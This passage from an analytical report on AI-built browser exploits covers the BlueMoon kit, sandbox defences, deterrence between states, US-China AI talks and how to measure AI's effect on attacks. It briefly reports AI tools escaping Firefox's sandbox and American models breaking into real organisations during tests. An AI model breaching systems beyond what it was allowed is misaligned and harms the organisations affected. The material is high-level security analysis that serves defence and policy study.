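An exploit also doesn't stop working as soon as someone else finds the same flaw. The finder may be another spy agency that keeps quiet. Even if the finder reports the flaw, the fix can take months, as the queue in Chrome 153 showed, and some users will install it late.

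AI can also help a state replace the exploit chains it loses. At the old rate, a state that wanted one working chain at all times had to replace it about every six years. At 50%, it would need about two new ones a year. A team that takes many months over each chain would struggle to keep up, but a team with a model that can write them in weeks would not. AI therefore makes a stockpile less valuable and the ability to make new exploits quickly more valuable.

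### Defences that slow an attacker and defences that block one

Some defences only make an attack more laborious. Operating systems, for example, load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker first has to find out where they are. This works well against people, who get tired and have limited time, but less well against a model that can try hundreds of approaches overnight. ExploitBench's grader rearranged memory before every check, but Mythos Preview still exploited many of the flaws.

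Other defences make a whole type of attack impossible. The best evidence that these work against AI comes from Mozilla. In JavaScript, objects inherit much of their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's process sandbox several times by changing the templates that its most privileged process used. Mozilla then locked the templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI tools, they saw many attempts to escape this way, and the lock had stopped them all.

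The same tools found other ways out. Firefox runs some third-party code in a separate sandbox, and one model escaped because Firefox did not fully check the values leaving it. A defence can still have mistakes in the places where it has to let data through.

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust are the most ambitious blocking defence. They prevent most errors that let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. All 11 critical flaws in Chrome 153 and 156 were errors of this kind, so memory-safe code could prevent many of the most dangerous ones. But most of Chrome is still written in C++, which allows such errors. Google is first rewriting in Rust the parts with a history of security flaws, such as the code that reads images and fonts, and hopes that AI will speed up work that would once have taken years.

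In the meantime, Google is making the old code safer. One measure stops Chrome from reusing a piece of memory while something still points to it, and Google hopes a related one will neutralise up to 90% of the flaws involving such reuse in the main part of its graphics process. It expects the benefit of these measures to shrink within a few years, because constant checks slow the browser.

There is little direct evidence of how well memory-safe code resists AI, and its benefits may be limited. Many of the 230 flaws in Chrome 153 were missing permission checks or misleading displays, which can occur in any language. One was a memory-type error that Google filed under "Rust" without explaining how it arose. Rust also wouldn't prevent logic errors in V8's compilers, such as the one BlueMoon exploited first.

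Some newer processors protect memory by attaching a small tag to each piece of memory and to each pointer, and stopping the program if the tags don't match. In a common design there are only 16 possible tags, so a random guess works about one time in 16, and two guesses in a row work about one time in 256. Each wrong guess usually crashes the program, which may alert a defender. Tagging blocks most simple attacks but only slows an attacker who finds a way to learn the tags. None of the browser tests described earlier included such hardware, so how well it protects against AI models is an open question.

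### Updated and neglected machines

Slayton's advice to compare particular opponents is useful here because the answer is very different for someone whose browser updates itself than for a power station running ten-year-old software. In the table, "the short run" means the next year or two.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Updated machines | Roughly even, with an advantage to attackers until a fix is installed | Probably favours defenders |
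| Neglected machines | Strongly favours attackers | Favours attackers until someone updates or replaces the machine |

For updated machines, the long-run forecast depends mostly on whether browser makers can stop adding flaws. Google's AI tools now check every change to Chrome, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users. They also look for small changes that make distant, long-harmless code unsafe, a problem older tools often miss. If this works, the supply of flaws should shrink, and defenders would get the advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. This outcome seems more likely than not for the big browsers, whose makers have money, early access to the best models and, in Mozilla's case, more than 100 people contributing code to the effort.

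Computers that aren't updated don't get this benefit, because a fix protects a computer only once it is installed. A computer that stopped updating at Chrome 148 is missing 1,072 fixes from the next two versions alone. Some of those fixes may be for flaws introduced after version 148, but the remaining flaws are still in its copy of Chrome and are now public, and AI makes it easier to write exploits for them.

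Many of these machines are hard to update. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who says that power plants and water systems often go years without updates because a change could stop them from working with other equipment or set off a chain of failures. Ordinary programs can also contain outdated browser code, even on computers whose owners keep their browsers up to date. Discord, for example, fell behind on updates to its built-in copy of Chromium.

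## What does this change for deterrence between states?

AI weakens some of the ways states discourage each other from hacking, but drive-by exploits mostly serve espionage, which states have rarely tried to deter. The bigger danger is probably that, in a crisis, a government that thinks its rival has much better AI may fear for its own networks and act too soon.

### Four ways to discourage an attack

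Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them believe they would lose more than they gain. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye argued that the common Cold War picture of deterrence, in which each side threatens to answer a nuclear attack with its own, is misleading when applied to hacking. Governments want to prevent every nuclear attack, but much hacking is more like crime, which they can only hope to reduce. Nye described four ways to discourage it.

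| Means | Why the attacker holds back | Must the defender know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The victim may retaliate, by hacking or with sanctions, indictments or force | Yes |
| Denial | The attack will probably fail or take too much effort | No |
| Entanglement | The attack would also hurt the attacker's own economy | No |
| Norms | The attacker's reputation would suffer | To some degree |

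Some theorists count only punishment and denial as deterrence, but Nye considers this mostly a question of words. He cites a case from 2009 as evidence that entanglement affects real decisions. China's army urged the government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank.

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) reject deterrence as the basis of American strategy. They argue that rival states are in constant contact online, so a state that holds back and reacts only after an attack can't shape how others behave. They recommend "persistent engagement", or constantly contesting rivals' operations. In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) says nuclear security depends on what the adversary believes,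 whereas security in cyberspace depends on keeping the initiative through continuous campaigns below the level of force.

Nye replied in *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published by The Strategist, that persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence because it makes attacking less worthwhile. A paper from the Dutch research centre HCSS, however, warns that the strategy is likely to provoke new forms of retaliation and speed up the spread of hacking tools.

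Constant contest better describes how states spy through web pages. Nye's view holds up better for attacks that would kill people or black out a country. He quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

### Spying that nobody expects to stop

Most serious intrusions are espionage, according to Nye. A drive-by exploit suits espionage because it lets an attacker secretly control one person's computer. Governments complain when they catch foreign spies but seldom threaten serious retaliation, since they spy too.

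The United States has tried to deter one kind of spying, the theft of trade secrets to help a country's own companies. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers for such theft. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, so the indictment looked like a mistake at first. In 2015 the United States threatened sanctions, and that September President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal intellectual property for economic advantage. Nye thinks the threats changed what China said and perhaps what it did.

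The later record is less encouraging. The 2024 American indictment accused the Chinese group APT31 of economic espionage, among other things, and the United States also sanctioned a Wuhan company it believed to be a front for Chinese intelligence. Two years later, APT31 was the first group seen using BlueMoon, and its targets included American mining companies and commodity traders. The group may have wanted political information from them, which the 2015 agreement doesn't cover. Even so, the indictment and sanctions didn't stop it from hacking American companies.

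### Working out who did it

When only a few teams could break into an updated browser, an exploit that did so gave investigators a short list of suspects. AI makes that list longer, and when several groups share an exploit kit, investigators can no longer use the exploit to tell them apart.

Suppose the other evidence, such as the malware and the choice of targets, fits the real attacker 20 times better than it fits any other suspect. If there are five suspects and all seem equally likely at first, the investigator ends up 83% sure of the right one:

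20 ÷ (20 + 4) ≈ 0.83

With 50 suspects, the same evidence leaves the investigator only 29% sure:

20 ÷ (20 + 49) ≈ 0.29

These invented numbers exaggerate the problem, because few states have a reason to attack any particular target. BlueMoon is a milder example. Investigators tied most of the groups to China through evidence other than the exploits, but one group remains unattributed. Proofpoint also found that the attackers set up the servers that delivered the kit on the day of each campaign or a few days before, so the servers had little history to link them to earlier attacks.

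People often blamed the wrong attacker for hacks before AI. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. The US Justice Department eventually identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

A government doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court to decide who attacked it. Nye points out that it can use human sources and intercepted messages as well as technical traces, and that the attacker never knows how well its deception worked. Convincing the public is harder, because the best evidence is often secret. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American accusation until a press leak suggested that the United States had been inside North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more believable but exposed a valuable source.

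AI companies could make attribution easier. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state group after watching what its users did with Claude, and it could publish much of its evidence without exposing a spy agency's sources. This doesn't help against attackers who run an open-weight model themselves.

### When an exploit is cheap to lose

A victim can punish an attacker without knowing who it is by reporting the flaw to the software maker. Once the maker fixes it, the attacker loses the exploit. Nye compares this to forcibly disarming the attacker. The ForumTroll attackers lost their exploit after Google fixed one flaw, which stopped their whole chain from working. BlueMoon's users lost theirs within two weeks of the first known attack.

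This punishment hurts only if the exploit is hard to replace. Losing a chain that took $3 million and many months of work is a serious setback, but the loss matters much less to a team that can have AI write another in a week. BlueMoon's developer may have lost both kinds of exploit at once, since AI could probably have replaced the browser exploits much more easily than the old Windows one.

Cheap exploits also make denial harder. Leaving punishment aside, an attack is worth trying if the chance of success (p) times the value of what the attacker would gain (V) is greater than the cost of the attack (C):

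p × V > C

Say the information on a target's computer is worth $5 million to a spy agency. If the attack costs $3 million, the agency needs a better than 60% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $200,000, it needs only a better than 4% chance. Faster patching would then deter the attack only if it lowered the chance of success to 4% or less. These values are invented, and the real saving is smaller because AI doesn't supply everything an operation needs.

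Denial can still work where a defence blocks a whole type of attack, as Firefox's locked templates did. Nye also expected defenders to discourage attackers by using up their time and resources. That part of his argument is weaker now, because running a model for longer costs little. An attacker who can't get through an updated browser may also turn to easier targets, such as the routers and security appliances that state groups already attack. In that case, the defence protects the browser's users but doesn't reduce spying much.

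### Shared economies and shared rules

Yang and Zhang argue in *Anthropic's Mythos model will make every country more vulnerable to economic disruption* that economic entanglement gives the United States and China a strong reason to negotiate about AI. They imagine a cyberattack that paralyses China's energy system and shuts its factories. The rest of the world would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts, much as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and prices would soar. They call this "mutual assured economic disruption" and conclude that having the most advanced model wouldn't make the United States safe.

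Their argument is convincing for sabotage but barely applies to spying. Stealing a diplomat's messages doesn't close any factories, so the attacker's own economy doesn't suffer. Entanglement also restrains some states much less than others. Nye's example is North Korea, which depends so little on the world economy. If open-weight models give such countries strong hacking skills, entanglement will restrain a smaller share of the states able to do serious damage.

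Norms have a different weakness. Nye thought a ban on hacking tools was hopeless, because the same program can be used for good or harm, and a state that destroyed its stockpile could quickly build another. AI strengthens both points, because a model that finds flaws for Mozilla to fix can also find them for spies, and it can rebuild a stockpile faster than people can.

He therefore preferred rules about targets, such as a peacetime ban on damaging power grids and other civilian services. In 2015 a United Nations expert group recommended such restraint, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed its report. Such a rule still makes sense when AI does the hacking, because it covers the damage, whatever tool causes it. But it would allow almost everything that spies have done with drive-by exploits.

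### Use it before it expires

A state with an exploit chain can use it now or save it for something more important. The choice depends partly on how long the chain will last. By the estimates in the previous section, a three-flaw chain used to have an 84% chance of surviving a year, and AI may have cut that to 12.5%. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the later use would be more valuable by this factor:

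1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.2 at the old rate, and 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8 at the new one

At the new rate, a later target would have to be worth eight times as much as today's to justify waiting, whereas at the old rate it would have to be only slightly better.

The groups that used BlueMoon behaved in line with this prediction. They adopted the kit quickly, even though its Windows exploit worked only on older versions, which ruled out many victims. Proofpoint infers from this that the deployment was rushed. A patient attacker would probably have waited for a better exploit.

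But BlueMoon is weak evidence that AI caused the rush. The fix was already public, so the groups knew their exploit would soon stop working whether or not anyone used AI to look for flaws. AI may have made it possible to build the kit in time, but Martin notes that Chinese groups hurried in the same way before earlier patches.

AI can also reduce the pressure to use exploits early, since a state that can write a new chain every few weeks doesn't need to worry much about losing one. That pressure should be strongest for states that can't easily replace their exploits, including those that rent.

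A state that uses an exploit early doesn't have to do damage right away. It can get into a network, leave a backdoor, and decide later what to do with it. This could make a crisis more dangerous, because a victim who finds the backdoor often can't tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare for sabotage.

### What a lead in AI does to both sides

A state with much better AI could find flaws in its rivals' networks and fix its own before they catch up. That would give it more freedom to spy, and perhaps to threaten. The NSA already uses Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that keeping the US lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

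He is right that the leader gets to fix flaws first. But a lead in attack doesn't make a country's own power grid less fragile. Nye cites Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who argued in 2010 that the United States should probably avoid starting a large cyber war because it depends so heavily on its networks. That dependence is still a good reason for caution, since old equipment in power stations is no easier to update than before.

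The country that is behind may worry that its rival will strike first, disabling its military communications or electricity before a war begins. It might plant backdoors in its rival's networks, or attack early in a crisis while it still can. No public evidence shows that any government has decided to do either because of AI. The fear would matter even if it were exaggerated, because governments act on what they believe.

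A disabling strike would be very hard to carry out. Nye explains that an attacker can't be sure when a cyberattack will take effect, how long it will last or how far it will spread, because the target may patch the flaw or recover quickly. An attacker who had to disable 20 separate networks at once, with a 90% chance of success on each, would have only about a 12% chance of disabling them all (0.9^20). The victim could also retaliate with missiles. Drive-by exploits are particularly unsuitable for such a strike because each depends on the right person loading a page in time, though they could help an attacker gain access beforehand.

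Fear can also restrain a country. Before the Second World War, the British overestimated how badly German bombers could damage London, which made them more reluctant to fight. But Nye also mentions Japan, whose leaders risked attacking Pearl Harbor partly because they thought an American embargo would strangle their country if they waited. A country falling behind in AI could react either way.

### Is Mythos like the atomic bomb?

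Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, War on the Rocks published *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), an essay comparing the model to the atomic bomb. Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, says he doesn't mean the two are equally destructive, since no exploit has killed people on that scale.

His first point is that Anthropic may be unable to control what it has made, just as the scientists who built the bomb tried to set conditions on its use and failed.

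The second point is about coercion. A state usually had to defeat another in battle before it could threaten it with ruin, until nuclear weapons removed that step. Krishnan thinks Mythos is likely to give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have. This would undermine persistent engagement, which assumes that the opponents are states and that American intrusions into their networks balance their intrusions into American ones. A criminal gang may have no network worth threatening. He predicts a period of "chaotic asymmetry" and cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months (between October 2026 and October 2027).

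Krishnan's precedent for losing control is the 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Others used the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and did about $10 billion of damage. The NSA's safeguards failed to keep the tools secret, and Krishnan worries that a commercial product has fewer.

Part of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that Mythos turns known flaws into working exploits 72.4% of the time, but that figure comes from the Firefox test, which measured something narrower.

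There are also good objections to comparing exploits with nuclear weapons. A software maker can make an exploit worthless by fixing the flaw it relies on, but nothing makes a nuclear bomb harmless from a distance. A state that demonstrates an exploit may never be able to use it again, whereas it can test a bomb in public and still have the rest of its bombs. The effects of a cyberattack are also much less certain, which makes the threat of one less frightening. Nye (2022) argues in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* that deterrence works in cyberspace, but differently from nuclear deterrence.

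The first two objections apply better to a single exploit than to a model that writes exploits. A patch removes one flaw, but the model can look for another. The model's owner can also show what it can do by publishing test scores or reporting hundreds of flaws for repair, while keeping other flaws secret. A state could also use hashes, as Anthropic did in April, by publishing the hash of an exploit now and revealing the document after the flaw is fixed. Rivals would then know that the state had a working exploit when it published the hash.

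The uncertainty about effects is harder to overcome. To coerce a government, an attacker must convince it that something specific and terrible will happen if it refuses. "We have a very good model" is a vague threat, and the government can respond by updating and disconnecting its most important systems. Krishnan is therefore more persuasive about losing control than about coercion. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI also helps defenders by fixing flaws in their software.

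### Keep the flaw or report it?

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Chrome can keep it for spying or tell Google. Keeping it leaves the country's own citizens exposed, because they use the same browser. In the United States, several departments weigh such cases in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

A simple version of the choice compares the benefit of using the flaw for a year (B) with the harm if a rival finds the same flaw and uses it against the country (H), multiplied by the chance that this happens (r). Keeping the flaw makes sense if:

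B > r × H

If the chance that someone else rediscovers the flaw is 5.7% a year, as the old estimate has it, the agency should keep the flaw unless the possible harm is more than about 17 times the benefit. If the chance rises to 50%, it should report the flaw as soon as the harm is more than twice the benefit. This calculation overstates the danger because it treats everyone who rediscovers a flaw as a rival, but keeping flaws still becomes less worthwhile when rivals have models that can find them.

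A state whose model can find flaws that no rival's can may instead feel safe keeping them secret. That is reasonable only while the lead lasts, and outsiders estimate the lead in months. A careful government might use such a flaw briefly and report it before rivals catch up. But it can't see its rivals' secret models, and its agencies can always find another target worth delaying the report for.

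Reporting a flaw also carries a risk, because the public fix helps attackers too. If a government has thousands of neglected machines in its hospitals and water plants, reporting a flaw may expose those machines more than staying silent would. That government has good reason to prepare the updates before it reports the flaw, but a long delay is hard to justify because a rival with a similar model may already know about it.

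Governments also have less control over this choice than they used to. Google and Mozilla now search their own code with AI and may fix a flaw while officials are still discussing it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China began official talks devoted only to AI in September 2026, the first of Donald Trump's second term, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American restrictions on selling chips to China, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

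Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this text with the Chinese government's, which is almost the same. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The ChinaTechNews headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither quoted text does.

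In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

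The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's report mentions no written text. A spoken promise can still be useful, but each side can later remember it differently, and "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

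A channel that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 for major cyber incidents gives some idea of what to expect. It used the centres that handled nuclear warnings. Eight days before the November 2016 American election, the United States used the channel to warn Russia about hacking. Russian activity seemed to slow, and the Obama administration called the warning a success. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved most of what they wanted.

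The new channel could help most with accidents. American models broke into real organisations during tests in the summer of 2026, and if one ever got into a Chinese government network, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. A state caught hacking could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway model, and the victim would find it hard to prove otherwise.

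Neither government has said whether the channel covers deliberate attacks made with AI's help, as the BlueMoon groups' attacks may have been. The published terms don't mention spying, secret flaws or help with identifying attackers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

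## What evidence would confirm or overturn these assessments?

Arguments about AI and browser attacks often mix up three claims: that AI can build a complete drive-by exploit chain alone, that AI has let more groups use such chains, and that the change favours attackers. Each could be true without the others. A laboratory might have a model that builds chains unaided but never let outsiders use it. New groups can get exploits from leaked kits without any AI. And even if AI gives many more groups exploit chains, browser makers might still gain the advantage by fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them.

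| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What we should see if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build a complete chain alone | Outside testers repeat the result on an up-to-date browser, and full records show that nobody helped | Models keep failing at the process sandbox however much they spend, or the records show that experts solved the hard steps |
| AI has widened the set of users | Groups with no known supplier turn up with browser exploits that share no code, and criminals attack before fixes ship | New users keep turning up with copies of the same few kits, or with exploits from known vendors |
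| The change favours attackers | Attackers break into more updated computers, though nobody is looking harder | Zero-days become rarer in the software that defenders search most, and spies turn to other ways in |

BlueMoon is poor evidence that AI has widened the set of users, because all the known groups used copies of one kit. Finding several unrelated groups using different exploits would be much stronger evidence.

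### Has early access to Mythos prevented attacks?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only some companies, which created something close to an experiment. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 American organisations that had the model against two groups, Chinese firms that couldn't get it and 26 other large firms outside China. He followed every flaw for the same length of time after publication, since recent flaws would otherwise look safer only because attackers had had less time to use them.

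Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The lower share therefore doesn't show that defenders are better off. If attackers use six of a firm's 300 flaws, and the firm then publishes 300 more that nobody attacks, the share halves but the firm's customers suffer just as many attacks.

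Mosk therefore finds no sign that the extra publications helped attackers, but no proof that defenders found flaws that attackers were about to use. If defenders had found such flaws, the number of zero-days in these firms' products should fall. He expects any fall to come late, because most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September were developed before Mythos Preview came out.

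It would also be hard to detect. These firms have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months, and chance alone often moves a total like that by five in either direction. Browsers have even fewer. If attackers use eight browser zero-days in an average year, chance would produce a year with four or fewer about one time in ten, so one quiet year would prove very little.

### Counting attacks

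The best attacks stay hidden for a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study of 18 zero-days, which found that attacks went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. At that pace, an attack that began in September 2026 would come to light in July 2027. The average leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

Low counts are also ambiguous because hidden attacks go uncounted. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reports "historical lows" for browser attacks in 2025, and this ambiguity applies to them too.

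Better detection can also raise the count of attacks, even when the number of attacks hasn't changed. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, about 45 (10%) more than in the previous six months. CrowdSec, a network of sensors, was the first to report 64 of the 495. According to CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), VulnCheck started using its reports only in 2025. Other sources would have caught some of those 64 flaws eventually, but a single new source can produce a rise of this size.

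Counts of AI-assisted attacks also depend on which attacks are included. AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). CSIS cites a figure from CrowdStrike, another security company, that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Such counts could include a gang that uses a chatbot to polish its emails but miss a spy who deletes the comments that would show an exploit was written by AI.

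Security companies also benefit from alarm about AI attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces a shift in attackers' behaviour and promotes Google's AI defence product on the same page.

A better measure would be to examine the same number of randomly chosen computers, in the same way, every year. This would be expensive and would catch few browser attacks, but a rise in the number caught couldn't be the result of a more thorough search.

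### Prices, shared discoveries and losses

If AI makes browser exploits easier to build, their price should fall. But prices also change for several other reasons, some of which would mean the opposite for defenders.

| What changes | Price of an exploit | Number sold |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes exploits cheaper to build | Falls | Rises |
| Browser defences improve | Rises | Falls |
| More governments want exploits | Rises | Rises |
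| Exploits stop working sooner | Falls | Could go either way |

A falling exploit price could therefore mean that attackers are getting stronger or that their exploits are expiring faster. Knowing how many exploits are sold and how long each keeps working would help distinguish these explanations, but brokers publish only the maximum they will pay.

The rate at which two parties find the same flaw is also uncertain. RAND estimated it at 5.7% a year by comparing one private collection of flaws with public disclosures. If two spy agencies hold the same flaw and neither reports it, that comparison misses the overlap. Ablon, a RAND researcher, acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. Hanno Böck, a journalist who covers computer security, says the rate is impossible to know without seeing everyone's secret flaws. He is right about the overall rate, but the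 estimate is still useful as a rough minimum for the 207 flaws in the study.

Browser makers could now produce a more current figure by publishing how many outside reports describe flaws that their own AI tools had already found. That figure would overstate the overlap for an attacker with unusual methods, because outsiders and browser makers increasingly use similar models.

Financial losses are the least useful measure for browser attacks. A stolen diplomatic message has no market price, and victims of espionage often don't know that they are victims. Most of the total losses come from crime, and criminals can steal a great deal without a browser exploit. CSIS estimates that North Korea stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and stresses that the country's hackers added AI to established methods, such as getting remote jobs under false names.

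IAPS wants the United States to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to see whether AI is raising the number of incidents. It could count incidents the same way each year, but it would miss any that nobody noticed.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Published figures for the time to exploit range from a week before the patch to 80 days after the flaw is published, because they measure different things.

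ZeroDayClock groups exploited flaws by the year in their catalogue number, according to its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*. Garrity groups them by when evidence of an attack appeared, however old the flaw was. Google measures its average from the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Other companies, including Rapid7 and CrowdStrike, report how many exploited flaws came under attack within a short period (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*; Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*).

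| Reported by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Google's average time from patch to first attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| ZeroDayClock | Median time from publication to first sign of an attack, by the flaw's year | 771 days for 2018, half a day for 2024, zero for 2025 and for 2026 up to May |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to first evidence of an attack, by the year of that evidence | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
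| Pogorelec | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% |
| CrowdSec | Share of 332 exploited flaws attacked within a day of publication | 36%, from late 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Cerrudo | Share of exploited flaws with public exploit code that attackers used within 48 hours | 91% |

All of these figures cover only the 1 to 2% of flaws that somebody attacked, so the 91% doesn't mean that attackers use nearly every flaw with public exploit code.

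ZeroDayClock and Garrity both use VulnCheck's list, but for 2026 one gives a median delay before attackers use a flaw of zero and the other gives 80 days. Most of the difference comes from how they group the flaws by year. Suppose that, of each year's flaws that attackers ever use, they use 40% immediately and 60% after two years. The median for flaws from 2018 is then two years. In May 2026, the median for that year's flaws is zero because only the 40% used immediately have shown up so far, even though attackers haven't sped up.

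The older figures are probably too high. The American government's catalogue of exploited flaws opened in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in 2018 may be dated three years too late. ZeroDayClock partly corrects for this by using the dates of published exploit code. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site has defined its measure both as the time until an attack and as the time until an exploit exists. He works on a competing database, which listed 89 zero-days for 2024 when ZeroDayClock showed 320.

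The site's average for 2026 also varied, from 1.6 days in March to 20 hours in April and 2.4 days in May, when it was based on only 44 flaws. IAPS cited the 20-hour figure as a sign that AI was probably already speeding up attackers. But *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law that relies on the same data, warns that the data doesn't prove AI caused the fall.

Google's average has a different weakness, which is that one long-running attack can shift it a long way. If attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven:

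(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7

Google's *M-Trends 2026* interprets the average of minus seven to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists. That may be true, but the average alone doesn't establish it. The average was already negative in 2024, well before any model could build a browser exploit, so such models can't explain most of the fall since 2018.

Garrity's method can count old flaws, but a surge of new flaws can lower his median even if attackers are no faster. The number of flaws published grew by 45% in half a year. Attackers used about 200 of them within 31 days, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. The share of newly listed flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. So attackers had not clearly sped up by the middle of 2026.

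Later data is less reassuring. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to The Record. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 212, two thirds more than in 2025. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous known flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days, which is consistent with the idea that AI helps attackers work from published fixes. But the number of flaws published each month also doubled between January and August, giving attackers far more to choose from.

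Recorded attack dates are often wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 exploited flaws and found that most of the supposed attack dates were the days a catalogue listed the flaw. One data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which corrupted 40% of the dates in their first attempt. After they set aside the least reliable cases, only 59 flaws had evidence of an attack before evidence of a patch, with a median gap of 7.6 days.

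Few of these flaws are in browsers, and counting from the usual starting points hides the patch gap. For BlueMoon, the time to attack is minus six days counted from the patch, but 21 days counted from when the fix appeared in Chromium's public code. To see whether AI is speeding up this kind of work, someone would have to record the time from public fix to attack for every browser attack.

### How likely is it that AI helped build BlueMoon?

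Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the comments and logs that Proofpoint found in BlueMoon's code. Start from even odds that AI helped. If such traces are five times as likely when AI helps as when it doesn't, the probability rises to 83%. If they are only twice as likely, it rises to 67%:

5 ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 0.83 and 2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The ratio depends mostly on how often developers working without AI leave traces like these in a finished kit. If half of AI-assisted kits contain them, for example, the ratio is five when one in ten kits written without AI also does, and two when one in four does. Investigators could estimate the ratio by comparing kits from before 2023, when AI could hardly have helped, with kits whose developers are known to have used it.

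The four signs aren't independent, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied together. If they were independent, and each was twice as likely with AI, the combined ratio would be 16 and the probability, starting from even odds, would be 94%. The result also depends on the starting odds, so someone who began with a 20% probability that AI helped would end up at 56% with a ratio of five.

"AI helped" is also a much weaker claim than "AI made it possible". The stronger claim means that the developer couldn't have built the kit in time without AI. An expert who used a model to save a few days and a beginner who depended on it completely could leave exactly the same comments, so the comments don't help to tell them apart. If there is an 83% chance that AI helped, and a 30% chance (an invented figure) that its help was essential if so, the chance that AI made the kit possible is only about 25%:

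0.83 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25

The speed of the work doesn't show whether AI helped BlueMoon's developer, either. In RAND's data from before 2017, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. BlueMoon's developer had up to 21 days to write two browser exploits, which is fast but probably not beyond a good human team. Better evidence would be the missing handover document, an AI company's log of the work, or earlier kits that showed what the developer could do without AI.

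### A decisive test of what AI can do alone

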